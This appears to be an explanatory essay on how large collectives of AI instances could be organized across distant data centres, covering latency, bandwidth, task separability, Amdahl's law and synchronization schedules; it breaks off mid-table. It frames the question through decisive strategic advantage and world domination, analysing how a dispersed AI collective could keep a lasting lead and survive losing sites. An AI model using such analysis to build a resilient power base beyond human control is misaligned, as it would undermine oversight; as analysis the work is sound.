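# Hierarchical hybrid organization of AI collectives: fast local clusters, loosely synchronized distant nodes

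## Why must an AI collective choose between spreading out and staying close together?

An AI collective is a large group of AI systems that work toward shared goals. The members are often copies of one model, the trained program behind a system such as a chatbot. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context and memory, so two instances of the same model can work on different tasks with different information. A firm might use several hundred instances to build one piece of software, with some writing code and others testing it.

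The instances in an AI collective run on chips, which can be kept in one building or spread across many places. Keeping them together lets the instances coordinate quickly, but one accident can stop them all. If the chips are spread out, an accident stops only a few instances, but coordination is slower. This trade-off is the dispersal-clustering dilemma. The hierarchical hybrid is a proposed way around it, in which instances coordinate tightly within local groups and distant groups exchange information only occasionally.

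Much of the interest in the problem comes from a debate about power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the circumstances, since one that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a blog series, says that much AI policy thinking assumes such an advantage is possible, and proposes to check this assumption one pathway at a time.

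An AI could gain a lead by running many copies of itself. Bostrom (2014) observed in *Superintelligence* that software can fill all the available hardware with copies that keep its skills, whereas every new human starts out helpless. He also expected a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the conflicts of purpose that slow human organizations. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. To count as a superintelligence, they require the system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem.

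AI collectives could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run ten billion instances for each one running today. They warn that the trend may break, and that larger models may absorb much of the gain. Even if the trend holds, the number of instances is a poor measure of what they can do together, which depends on how much time they lose waiting for each other and how much of the collective survives a failure.

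### One site or ten

An AI collective might run all 10,000 of its instances in one data centre. They would form a cluster, which is a group of instances and chips joined by fast links at one site. An instance that needed another's latest result would get it almost at once, but if a flood shut the building, the entire collective would stop.

If the same 10,000 instances are spread evenly over ten distant sites, the flood stops 1,000 of them and leaves 9,000 running. However, this arrangement slows communication even on ordinary days. Each instance shares its site with only 999 of the 9,999 others, so if it consults them at random, about nine in ten messages have to travel between sites. Latency, the time a message takes to arrive, is longer on those routes, and better equipment can reduce it only so far because no signal travels faster than light. Each site's information about the others also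 goes out of date while messages travel, a problem known as staleness.

How much distance hurts a collective depends on the work. Instances that search separate archives barely need each other until the end, while instances that repair the same program at the same time constantly need fresh results from one another to continue. This close dependence is called tight coupling, and it can make a dispersed collective both slower and less reliable than one at a single site. Suppose that each site has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest. A one-site collective then has a 1% chance of stopping. If a collective is spread over ten sites and needs all of them running to work at all, its chance of a complete stop is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

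If the ten sites can work without each other, the same 9.6% is the chance of losing at least one site, which usually means losing a tenth of the collective. Average losses over many years are 1% of capacity whether the collective has one site or ten. Dispersal changes the pattern of loss, so that small failures happen fairly often and a total failure almost never does. This matters a good deal to a collective whose value lies in a lasting lead over rivals, and less to one doing routine work that can start again next week.

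### What the hybrid would do

The hybrid keeps the ten sites but changes what travels between them. Suppose the collective is building a large software system. Each cluster takes one component, and its instances read and correct each other's drafts all day over the fast local links. Perhaps once a day, the clusters send each other only progress summaries, test results, changes of plan, and sometimes updates to the model that all the instances share. Working independently between these exchanges is called loose synchronization.

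Authority follows the same division. One cluster may act as a hub, which the others depend on for coordination. Instances at the hub set the goals, assign the components and define the interfaces between components. Instances in each cluster decide how to build their own part, and when contact is slow they make local choices without asking permission. If contact fails, they keep building against the last agreed interface but don't change it, because another cluster may be relying on it. Decisions that must be the same for every cluster have to wait until enough clusters can take part.

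The usual models are two existing practices, mission command and edge computing. Under mission command, a military commander states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates choose the means. Edge computing processes data near its source and sends only what is needed to distant data centres.

The case for the hybrid rests more on latency, the time it takes to get a first reply, than on bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass in a second. More cable adds bandwidth but cannot overcome the speed of light, which Genewein and colleagues list among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. High bandwidth is still a serious reason to expect flatter organizations, and it is not obvious that AI instances need a hierarchy at all. The same report points out that human organizations build deep hierarchies partly because people exchange information so slowly, while AI instances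 may communicate fast enough for an AI chief executive to talk, almost literally, to every employee.

### Where the idea comes from

*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) examined the physical limits on "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets. Sandberg noted that the faster such a machine runs, the more processing steps it completes during any given delay. The designer can keep the machine small or avoid long-range communication, and once the parts are as dense as physics allows, dividing the machine into modules will help. Sandberg's reason for spreading the machine out was easier cooling rather than safety, though a dispersed machine is also harder to supply with energy.

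Anders Sandberg returned to the subject in a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, which uses the ratio L/t, where L is the time a signal takes to cross the system and t is the time one step of local processing takes. When the ratio is near one, as it roughly is in the human brain, the parts can stay synchronized. When it is much larger, a part completes many steps before a signal from the far side can reach it. For systems that large, Sandberg proposes a hierarchy of subsystems, each synchronized internally, that communicate with each other on slower timescales. This is the closest early statement of the hybrid. His argument from physics shows that such a system could exist, but it doesn't address what kinds of work the system would be good at or what would happen if a subsystem failed.

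Keith Henson's *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (2012) raises a social version of the worry. Henson argued that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it does not know the current situation. He then asked how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up into smaller units, citing Magellan's expedition, which was out of touch for three years, as a historical case. For a collective of copies, the equivalent danger is drift, in which nodes begin with the same plan but gradually come to follow different ones.

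In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described both arrangements but did not combine them. He expected very fast minds that work as a team to settle in the same building, since at a millionfold speedup a signal across the globe would seem to take as long as a jet flight does to a person. He also defined collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that, overall, vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many general domains. Such a system could be loosely or tightly integrated. His example of a loose one is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. At the tight extreme, the members become one mind. The hybrid would have something like a single mind at each site and something like MegaEarth between the sites.

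Bostrom described a form of loose synchronization in which a billion copies of a program could periodically merge their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He added that the copies must store what they know in a standard format. Another drawback, which he did not discuss there, is that every copy works with information up to an hour old until the next merger.

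He also wrote that collectives do best on problems whose parts people can solve in parallel and check separately. A loosely integrated collective of any size may fail at problems with many interdependencies and no separately checkable steps, and he suggested that some types of "strategic cognition" might be such problems. If he is right, some of the thinking that a decisive advantage requires may have to happen in one place.

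*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on that chapter, adds that ordinary organizations are slow compared with their members. When somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react immediately, but only because the company has already worked out procedures and incentives, perhaps over months or years. The hybrid would rely on the same division between slow joint planning and fast local action. One commenter on the post claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organization. Others replied that earlier scientists had simply taken the easy discoveries. The claim came from an unpublished analysis, and nobody in the thread had data to distinguish the explanations, so it is weak evidence that adding minds helps little.

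Later forum arguments supplied the missing reason for dispersal. On this view, an AI would do better as a coordinated population of agents than as a single one, because small agents can handle simple tasks with few resources, local agents can respond without waiting for a distant centre, and a population is less likely than an individual to be lost all at once. The last point is weaker than the others, because protection against total loss depends mainly on where the hardware and data are and little on the number of agents. A single program that runs on millions of computers, with its data stored in several places, also survives the loss of half of them, though it runs slower.

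Critics also argued that agents that share less will miss more of the patterns that appear only when observations are combined. For example, several hotel workers may each notice something slightly odd, but only someone who hears from all of them can reconstruct the crime. They added that copies may come into conflict if their goals refer to themselves or their own location, because identical code then gives different copies different interests. One commenter described a simple hybrid, in which a computer on Earth and another on Mars make small decisions alone but work out large plans together, and asked whether this was one agent or two.

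Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives* is about this subject, and the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* lists it as further reading alongside Bostrom's book. The question is still unsettled. Genewein and colleagues can imagine both huge collectives of similar instances that continuously share knowledge over great distances and a market of very different specialists. They leave open which form of organization would arise in which situation, and whether a group of near-identical language models gains much from working together.

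### Three tests

Whether a hybrid would work for a given task comes down to locality, tolerance of staleness, and independence.

Locality means that most exchanges stay inside clusters, but the share that needs to stay local can be very high. If a share *f* of exchanges cross between sites, and each of these takes *r* times as long as a local one, the average exchange takes 1 + *f*(*r* − 1) times as long as a local exchange. Suppose that *r* is 100. With random contact across ten sites, *f* is about 0.9 and the average exchange takes about 90 times as long as a local one. If the collective keeps 95% of exchanges local, the average still takes about six times as long, and at 99% it takes about twice as long.

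That calculation assumes that instances wait for each reply. They don't need to wait if distant nodes can act well on stale information. Clusters that test chemical compounds can use yesterday's list of failures, and at worst they repeat a few trials. But if clusters share a budget, using yesterday's balance is unsafe because two of them may spend the same money. Designers therefore have to measure how fast decisions get worse as information ages.

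Independence means that no single site is indispensable. A hub fails this test if the other nodes cannot continue without it. If the hub and a standalone site each have a 1% yearly chance of failure, ten sites that all depend on the hub are at least as likely to stop completely as the standalone site. The only copy of a database creates the same risk, as does a cluster with a skill that no other cluster has. Giving each specialty to one cluster keeps exchange local but makes every cluster harder to replace, and keeping a spare for each specialty uses up capacity.

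Nobody appears to have built a large AI collective on this plan and measured it against all three. The evidence covers parts of the proposal: how computer networks divide local from global work, whether distant data centres can train one model, how teams of AI agents perform under a coordinator, and what military units do when they lose contact with headquarters. Success in each of these fields would make the hybrid more plausible but would not show that the parts work together.

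## How closely must the parts of an AI collective work together?

What a collective loses by spreading out depends on which parts end up far apart. The chips that run a single instance may exchange data thousands of times a second, while groups working on separate projects may need to share plans only once a day. Two other kinds of exchange fall between these rates. Agents, which are instances that carry out assigned work on their own, message each other about a common task. Copies of one model can also share what they have learned by sending updates to its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

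### Latency and bandwidth

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, a delay of 5 ms for every 1,000 km (Cruzes, 2026, *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*). A signal between two data centres 10,000 km apart therefore takes at least 50 ms, and a round trip at least 100 ms. Real messages take longer because cables rarely follow the shortest route and the equipment along the way adds delay. Radio signals travel at nearly the full speed of light but need a clear line of sight (Sandberg, 2018, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*). Even a perfect radio link would cut the delay by only a third.

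Large messages also take time to pass through the link. The total time for one exchange is roughly

t = α + M/β

where α is the fixed delay before any data arrive, M is the size of the message and β is the bandwidth. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of language models running on chips, uses a version of this formula that closely fits measured times.

Suppose a link carries 50 gigabytes (GB) a second, about what one 400-gigabit network card can handle. Over 10,000 km, latency and limited bandwidth contribute equally to the delay when a message is 2.5 GB. Latency causes most of the delay for much smaller messages, so a faster link barely helps. For much larger messages, bandwidth matters most and distance makes little difference.

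Large messages also gain the most from better networks. Sandberg cites a trend of internet users' bandwidth growing 50% a year, which would multiply it by nearly 60 in a decade.

### Chips inside one instance

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute each token by passing data through a stack of layers. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so operators split them across several chips. In tensor parallelism, each chip computes part of every layer, and the chips must add their partial results together before any of them can continue. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) explains that this happens twice in every layer for each new token. In its measurements, communication took 30–40% of text generation time, even over fast links. The chips stall during each exchange, and *A Switch-Centric In-Network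 Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports that the main open-source serving programs do not, by default, run other computation while they wait.

These messages are small, between 128 kilobytes (KB) and 1 megabyte (MB) for text generation, according to *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). At 50 GB a second, 128 KB takes less than 3 microseconds to send. A distance of 10,000 km would add 50 milliseconds, about 19,000 times the sending time.

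If every layer of an 80-layer model is divided between two sites 10,000 km apart, each token needs 160 exchanges. Each exchange takes at least 50 ms, so each token takes at least 8 seconds. A 500-token message, which takes 5 seconds at an ordinary speed of 100 tokens a second, would take more than an hour. This is the best case, since it assumes the computation takes no time and both sites send their results at the same moment. A common method instead passes the partial sums around a ring of chips and then passes the totals around again. With one chip at each site, each exchange then requires two trips, which raises the minimum to 16 seconds per token.

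How fast an instance writes limits how far apart its chips can be. An instance that writes 100 tokens a second has 10 ms for each token, or about 62 microseconds for each of the 160 exchanges and the computing that goes with it. Light travels about 12.5 km through fibre in that time, but computing takes up most of it, so the chips have to be much closer together.

Singhania and colleagues found that communication seriously slowed the work even inside one supercomputer. They ran a 70-billion-parameter model on 4 chips in one server, then on up to 32 chips in eight servers. With tensor parallelism, the time to finish a batch of work fell at first, but beyond 16 chips it levelled off or rose. To reduce the delay, they used a small hierarchy in which the chips in each server combine their results locally, chips in different servers exchange the combined results, and each server then shares out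 the totals. This was up to 3.6 times as fast as the standard method for some message sizes. Between two distant sites, the method would need only one long trip per exchange, which gives the 8-second minimum. No arrangement of this kind can do better, because it would still need 160 exchanges.

Dividing the model between layers reduces the number of exchanges. If the first 40 layers are at one site and the last 40 at the other, data cross once on the way through the model, and the finished token then returns to the first site, where it is used to compute the next one. The two crossings take 100 ms per token, one-eightieth of the delay from dividing every layer. Eight groups of layers on nearby chips require seven transfers between groups, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) describes their effect on latency as quite small.

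Even so, an instance divided this way over 10,000 km could generate at most ten tokens a second. Its chips would also be idle much of the time unless they worked on other conversations while waiting. In Mirzaei and Mitra's model, W tasks passing through P groups of chips take W + P − 1 steps. Eight groups are therefore idle 87.5% of the time with one task, but only about 7% with 100 tasks. Distant sites could serve many agents this way at a good total rate, but each agent would still generate tokens slowly.

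Bandwidth becomes important once the chips are close together. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calculates how much bandwidth limits the speed of a model with 671 billion parameters. Within a layer, each token goes to nine of the model's many specialized parts, called experts. Sending tokens to the experts and back limits the model to 67 tokens a second on 400-gigabit links, and to about 1,200 on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips at 900 GB a second. Both limits are theoretical and leave out the time light takes to travel between chips. Over 10,000 km, the same exchanges would take about 6 seconds per token on either network.

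DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the hardware. Links inside its servers carried about four times as much data as links between servers, so the engineers grouped the experts by server and limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. A token crossed the slow link to each of those servers once, and fast local links carried it to the experts there.

### Agents, copies and groups

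Agents working on one task usually exchange text, and writing the text takes far longer than sending it. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token message takes 5 seconds to write, and a network round trip of 100 ms adds 2% to that. If the sender also spends a minute thinking about the problem first, the round trip adds less than 0.2%.

This changes the test of locality considerably. The ratio *r* of the time a distant exchange takes to the time a local one takes can easily be 100 or more if it counts only the message's travel time. If it also counts the time spent writing the message, it is 1.02 for these agents. Ten sites whose instances contact each other at random would then lose less than 2%, and there would be little reason to keep conversations local.

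An agent that works a thousand times faster writes the message in 5 ms, so the 100 ms round trip takes twenty times as long as the writing. The whole exchange falls from 5.1 seconds to 105 ms, which is only about 49 times faster. The value of *r* rises to 21, and if agents contact each other at random across ten sites, the average exchange takes 19 times as long as a local one. The collective would have to keep 95% of its exchanges local to bring the average down to twice the local time.

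When messages are short, network delay can matter even at today's generation speeds. An agent asking permission to edit a shared file might need a reply of only five tokens, which takes 50 ms to write, while the round trip across an ocean takes 100 ms. A few such requests an hour make no difference, but a task that needs one for every line of code would run much more slowly than it would locally.

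The time it takes to send a model update depends mainly on bandwidth. At one byte per parameter, a full copy of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters is 671 GB. Sending it takes about 13 seconds at 50 GB a second, and the light delay adds only 0.4%. If the copies merge what they know once an hour, as in Bostrom's example, the transfer takes less than half a per cent of their time. On a link with a fiftieth of the capacity, it takes 11 minutes, or almost a fifth of each hour.

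Cruzes argues that frontier training cannot be spread over distant data centres, whatever the bandwidth, because the networks that join chips in a training cluster need very low latency. A round-trip limit of 1 ms keeps the whole cluster within a radius of about 50 km. The argument holds when all the chips synchronize at every step, but it does not cover newer methods in which each site trains alone for long periods between exchanges.

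Sharing plans demands the least from the network. A detailed plan of 5,000 tokens is about 20 KB of text, less data than chips send in a single exchange. If groups share their plans once a day, their information about each other is half a day old on average, so the 50 ms network delay makes no practical difference. They could share plans every minute for fresher information, but each group would spend more time reading the others' plans and reconsidering its own work.

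The table sets out the four levels. The sizes for chips come from measured workloads, and the other rows are calculations for plausible cases.

| Exchange | Size | Frequency | Tolerable delay | Effect of 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in one instance | 128 KB to 1 MB | 160 times per token | Tens of microseconds | At least 8 seconds per token |
| Agents on one task | About 2 KB | Every few seconds or minutes | About half a second | Adds 2% to a 5-second message |
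| Copies sharing model updates | 671 GB | Hourly or daily | Minutes | Adds 0.4% to a 13-second transfer |
| Groups sharing plans | About 20 KB | Daily | Hours | None in practice |

### Subjective distance

The same 100 ms is a short wait for today's agents but would be a long one for agents a thousand times faster. The ratio of signal time to step time measures this difference. Sandberg called it S in his 1999 paper on Jupiter brains and estimated it at between 0.001 and 0.01 for the microprocessors of the time. For two agents 10,000 km apart that take 5 seconds to write a message, S is 0.01, so relative to their pace of work they are about as close together as the parts of a 1999 microprocessor. For chips that have to finish an exchange every 62 microseconds, S over the same distance is 800.

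A larger S makes the same place feel bigger. Sandberg estimated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 km before delays began to slow it down, because the human mind acts as a whole over periods of a tenth of a second or more. The limit shrinks in proportion to speed, so the same mind would have to fit within 30 km at a thousand times human speed and within 30 m at a million times. A planet-sized system whose parts stay in step can complete only about 25 steps a second, according to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*

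In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson applied the same reasoning to a whole society of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains that typically run at a thousand times human speed. He calculates that ems at this speed must be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals have to arrive within their reaction time. He expects the centres of em cities to hold faster ems and those whose tasks are closely connected. Slower ems can join meetings anywhere in a city without moving.

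Keith Henson imagined ems running at a million times human speed. He allowed a delay of two subjective seconds in conversation, which limits a community to about 300 m, and concluded that civilization would break up into separate cultures of that size. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson replied that the distance over which people can talk without delay has never mattered that much. Societies kept a common culture when messages took weeks, and the size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. He accepted that ems might organize into some unit small enough for easy conversation, but expected important dealings at larger scales too. Running a million times faster should also cost a million times as much, so few ems might be able to afford it.

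Hanson's reply seems right about organizations. Subjective distance limits the size of a group that can work as if everyone were in one room, but organizations have long been much larger than that. The larger organization must, however, make do with old information. A commenter on the forum post *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* gave the present-day example of electronic markets, where trading machines decide so quickly that they cannot usefully consult similar machines more than a few kilometres away, because the situation changes before the message arrives. The commenter gives no data, but financial firms do pay to put their computers next to an exchange's.

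The brain already has the kind of hierarchy Sandberg proposed. People can react quickly although the brain as a whole is slow, because fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones step in when needed. He conjectured that more levels would allow much larger minds to remain unified. The brain is good evidence that slow supervision can work, but weaker evidence that it can work over long distances. By his figures, a nerve signal crosses the brain in about a millisecond, so most of the slowness at the top comes from processing rather than waiting for signals.

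### How large must a cluster be?

At today's speeds, latency requires only the chips that run a single instance to be close together. This cluster might be one server or a rack such as the 72-chip NVIDIA system, and even a small one can run many instances at once. A collective can otherwise place its agents almost anywhere on Earth without losing much time. The dispersal-clustering dilemma is therefore milder for current systems than the physics of the chips suggests, and a collective needs some other reason to gather all its agents in one place, such as cheaper power or large shared files.

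How far apart agents can be depends on the length of their messages and the speed at which they write. Suppose that a collective accepts a round trip equal to a tenth of the writing time. The greatest distance between two agents is then

d = 0.1 × (n/s) × 100,000 km

where n is the number of tokens in a message and s is the number written per second. The last figure is half the distance that light travels through fibre in a second, since the signal has to go both ways. With 500-token messages at 100 tokens a second, d is 50,000 km, more than the distance around the Earth. At DeepSeek's theoretical limit of 1,200 tokens a second, it falls to about 4,200 km. A thousandfold increase over today's speed brings it down to 50 km, so a cluster could cover a large city but not a country. If the messages are also ten times shorter, the limit is 5 km.

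Some techniques let the parts of an instance work farther apart. DeepSeek-V3 can guess an extra token at each step, and 80–90% of these guesses are accepted. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that this increases speed 1.8-fold. An instance divided between two sites could use the same technique to produce more text each time data crosses between them. If every layer were divided, however, it would still take more than 4 seconds per token.

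Instead of writing to each other in words, copies of the same model might directly share the internal numerical record that a model keeps of what it has read. This record takes about 70 KB per token in DeepSeek-V3 and 516 KB in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, compared with a few bytes for the text. For 500 tokens, the DeepSeek record is 35 MB and takes less than a millisecond to send at 50 GB a second, so latency still accounts for most of the delay. For a history of 100,000 tokens, it is 7 GB and takes 140 ms, while Llama's takes about a second. Agents that often exchanged whole histories would therefore have a reason to stay close together, though better long-distance links could remove it.

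All these limits assume that the sender waits for an answer. An agent with other useful work to do loses little during a long round trip, even if it thinks a thousand times faster than today's systems. How often agents have such work depends on the task.

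## What makes a task separable?

Large tasks rarely split into fully independent parts. The components of a program share data, for example, and the stages of a plan share a budget. A task can still be divided among distant groups if the dependence between them is low enough that delay doesn't cancel the gain from working apart.

### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly, but not negligibly, between them. He gave the example of a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Walls that insulate well but not perfectly separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature starts out uneven, it becomes nearly uniform within each room after a few hours, but across the whole building only after several days.

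Simon concluded that each group behaves almost as if the others did not exist over short periods, and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods. The heat flowing into a room depends on the average temperature of the room next door, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. The hybrid relies on the same property when its clusters send each other summaries instead of details.

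Four instances are enough to show the effect. Suppose A1 and A2 are partners at one site, and B1 and B2 at another. Each has an estimate of how many days a project will take, and continuously moves it towards each of the others' estimates at a rate equal to the gap between the two estimates times the strength of the link. The link between partners has a strength of 1 per hour, and each of the four links between the pairs has a strength of 0.01 per hour.

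Partners move towards each other from both sides, which closes the gap between them at a rate of 2. The links to the other pair pull both partners towards the same values and add 0.02. The average of each pair moves towards the other pair's average at a rate of 0.02, so that gap closes at 0.04. After *t* hours,

gap between partners = initial gap × e^(−2.02t)

gap between pair averages = initial gap × e^(−0.04t)

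The gap between partners' estimates halves every 21 minutes and the gap between the pair averages every 17 hours, so each pair settles about fifty times faster than the whole system. Suppose the estimates start at 0 and 10 days at one site and 20 and 30 at the other. After two hours, partners differ by 0.2 days, so each site's average describes its pair almost completely from then on. The two averages, which began 20 days apart, still differ by 18.5.

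*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) had already shown that nearly decomposable systems in general can be approximated as a set of independent groups plus a slower system with one variable for each group. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) related the accuracy of this approximation to the strongest coupling between groups and to the groups' internal structure.

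Weak links also add up. With ten pairs instead of two, and the same 0.01 link between every two instances in different pairs, partners settle only 11 times faster than the whole. With a hundred pairs, they settle only twice as fast, and the groups are hardly separate. A collective that divides a task among more and more sites can therefore lose separability even if no single link becomes stronger.

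Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of conceivable systems but common in nature. He noted an exception in the economy, where most industries deal mainly with a few others but consumers have strong links to nearly all of them. A shared database or hub could similarly have strong links to nearly every part of an AI collective.

Human organizations are weaker evidence about how separable tasks are than they seem. Simon argued that interactions within them are limited partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time. Departments may therefore reflect the limits of workers as much as the structure of tasks, and AI instances may not share those limits.

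Separate parts also limit the damage from interruptions. In Simon's parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus has to start again whenever a phone call interrupts him, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one in hand. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, though most run to ten. Either way, a collective whose sites sometimes fail should prefer tasks with intermediate results that it can store and pick up again.

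### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

Simon's theory needs numbers for the strength of each link, which nobody has for most real tasks. The sociologist James D. Thompson offered a rougher classification in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, describe his three types:

- In pooled interdependence, no work passes between units, but each contributes to the whole. An example is ten clusters that each translate different books.
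- In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is another's input, as when one cluster transcribes recordings and a second translates the transcripts.
- In reciprocal interdependence, work goes back and forth. One cluster designs a robot's arm and another writes its control software. A heavier arm needs new software, and the limits of the software may in turn require a lighter arm.

Delay affects the three types differently. The translators of separate books need only common standards, such as an agreed list of terms. If the transcribers send their work once a day, the first translation comes out a day late, but after that the two clusters can produce as much as they would side by side. The robot designers face the delay in every round. If they need 30 rounds, they would take at least a month synchronizing daily, but 30 hours in one cluster at an hour per round.

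Thompson's advice on grouping follows from this. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists his claims that rational organizations first put reciprocally dependent positions together in a local group with some autonomy, then sequentially dependent ones, and finally group the rest by similarity. If a group cannot contain all the reciprocal work, the organization links several groups into a larger one that is still as local as possible. Committees handle any remaining sequential dependence, and task forces handle any remaining reciprocal dependence. This structure closely resembles a hierarchical hybrid, though Thompson offered these claims as propositions for others to test.

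Victor and Blackburn objected that the scale ranks the types but does not measure them, so it cannot show whether three pooled links matter more than one reciprocal link. They proposed an index of how much a unit depends on another:

dependence = (F² + B²) / (F² + B² + R²)

F is the part of the unit's results that the other unit controls outright, B is the part that depends on matching the other's action, and R is the part the unit controls itself. In the article's example, a sales manager's results depend entirely on whether a credit manager approves an order, so the sales manager's index is 1. The credit manager can avoid a loss of 4 by refusing the order and gains 2 by making the same choice as the sales manager. The formula gives the credit manager an index of 0.2, but the article prints 0.33, which is the result without squaring the terms.

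One cluster can depend heavily on another that barely depends on it. If the link between them fails, the first may stop while the second continues almost normally. A planner who counts only the messages between them would miss this difference.

### When more sites stop helping

Dividing a task is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it costs. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that must run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. If that part is a share *s* of the job, then N processors, or N sites, can speed it up by at most

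1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

When *s* is 10%, even an unlimited number of sites cannot finish more than ten times as fast as one.

Amdahl's law in this form assumes that coordination is free. For distant sites, the total time needs another term:

T(N) = S + P/N + x·d

S is the time for the sequential part, P is the time one site would need for the rest, x is the number of exchanges between sites that hold up the job, and d is the delay each one causes. If x grows with the number of sites, the total delay, xd, eventually outweighs the time saved by dividing the work.

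Suppose a job takes one site 100 hours, of which 10 are sequential. Each extra site adds 540 exchanges, and each exchange stops the whole job for 6 seconds while an agent writes a message and waits for it to arrive. These stops total 54 minutes per extra site.

| Sites | Hours if exchanges are free | Hours with exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 28 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 19 | 27.1 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 31.6 |
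| 100 | 10.9 | 100 |

Ten sites are best. Twenty are no faster than five, and a hundred are no faster than one.

At today's speeds, the structure of the task matters much more than the distance between the sites. Only about 0.1 of the 6 seconds is network delay, and without it ten sites would still take 27.0 hours. If the task were divided so that it needed a tenth as many exchanges, 32 sites could finish in 15.6 hours.

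If the agents become a thousand times faster, one site finishes the job in 360 seconds, but each exchange between sites still takes at least 0.1 seconds. Two sites are then fastest, at about 255 seconds, and six take longer than one.

The example is pessimistic because it assumes that every exchange stops all the sites. In practice, some exchanges happen at the same time, and agents can do other work while they wait. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real teams of AI agents follow Amdahl's law.

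### How often should distant groups synchronize?

Fewer exchanges save time but leave each group with older information. A simple model can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that two clusters agree completely after each synchronization and then drift apart, so that the cost of their mismatch rises steadily at a rate *b*. After T hours this cost is bT, and its average over the interval is bT/2. If each synchronization costs *c*, the cost per hour is c/T. The total average cost is

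bT/2 + c/T

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when b/2 = c/T², which gives

T = √(2c/b)

Suppose each synchronization loses 1 hour of work (c = 1) and the share of working time wasted by mismatch grows by 2 percentage points for each hour the clusters spend apart (b = 0.02). The best interval between synchronizations is then 10 hours, and the average loss is 0.2 hours for every hour worked, half from mismatch and half from synchronization. Warehouse managers use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock.

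The exact interval matters little between 5 and 20 hours. Synchronizing at either end of that range raises the loss only from 0.2 to 0.25. Synchronizing every hour raises it to just over 1, which means coordination uses up all the clusters' time.

In the same model, the loss at the best interval, √(2bc), can serve as a rough measure of separability. When this loss reaches 1, which happens at b = 0.5 if c is still 1 hour, no schedule makes working apart worthwhile. The collective then has to find a faster way to synchronize, divide the task differently, or bring the clusters together.

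Real mismatches may not grow steadily. If one cluster makes a wrong assumption and builds on it, each new step can make the error harder to undo. If the cost of mismatches grows with the square of time, with the same b and c, the best interval falls from 10 hours to about 4.2. The cost of merging may also rise with the time apart, but if it rises in proportion to that time, the best interval stays the same because the extra cost per hour is constant.

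The model also leaves out errors that nobody can reverse at the next synchronization, such as spending the same money twice. It doesn't let clusters contact each other as soon as something important changes, which would usually be better than waiting for a fixed time.

### Who should decide?

Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book, is about organizations whose members want the same thing but know different things. Sending and processing information uses resources, so the designer has to work out which messages are worth sending. The theory leaves out conflicts of interest, which is a serious gap for firms but perhaps a smaller one for copies of one model.

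A model from Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, is useful for working out an example. A firm has two divisions, each with local conditions θ that only its manager can see, and each division needs a decision d. The first division's profit is

−(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

and the second's has the same form. The first term is the loss from a decision that does not fit local conditions. The second is the loss from two decisions that do not match, and δ measures how much this matters. For a multinational company, a common product design saves money, but a design for local tastes sells better.

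Suppose both managers want the highest total profit, and their local conditions are independent and average zero. With full information, they can choose the best pair of decisions. Without contact, each does best by setting d to θ/(1 + 2δ), which only partly adapts to local conditions because the other manager cannot adjust to match. The table compares the losses with those of a fixed plan that sets both decisions to zero.

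| Importance of matching (δ) | Fixed plan | Local decisions without contact | Full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
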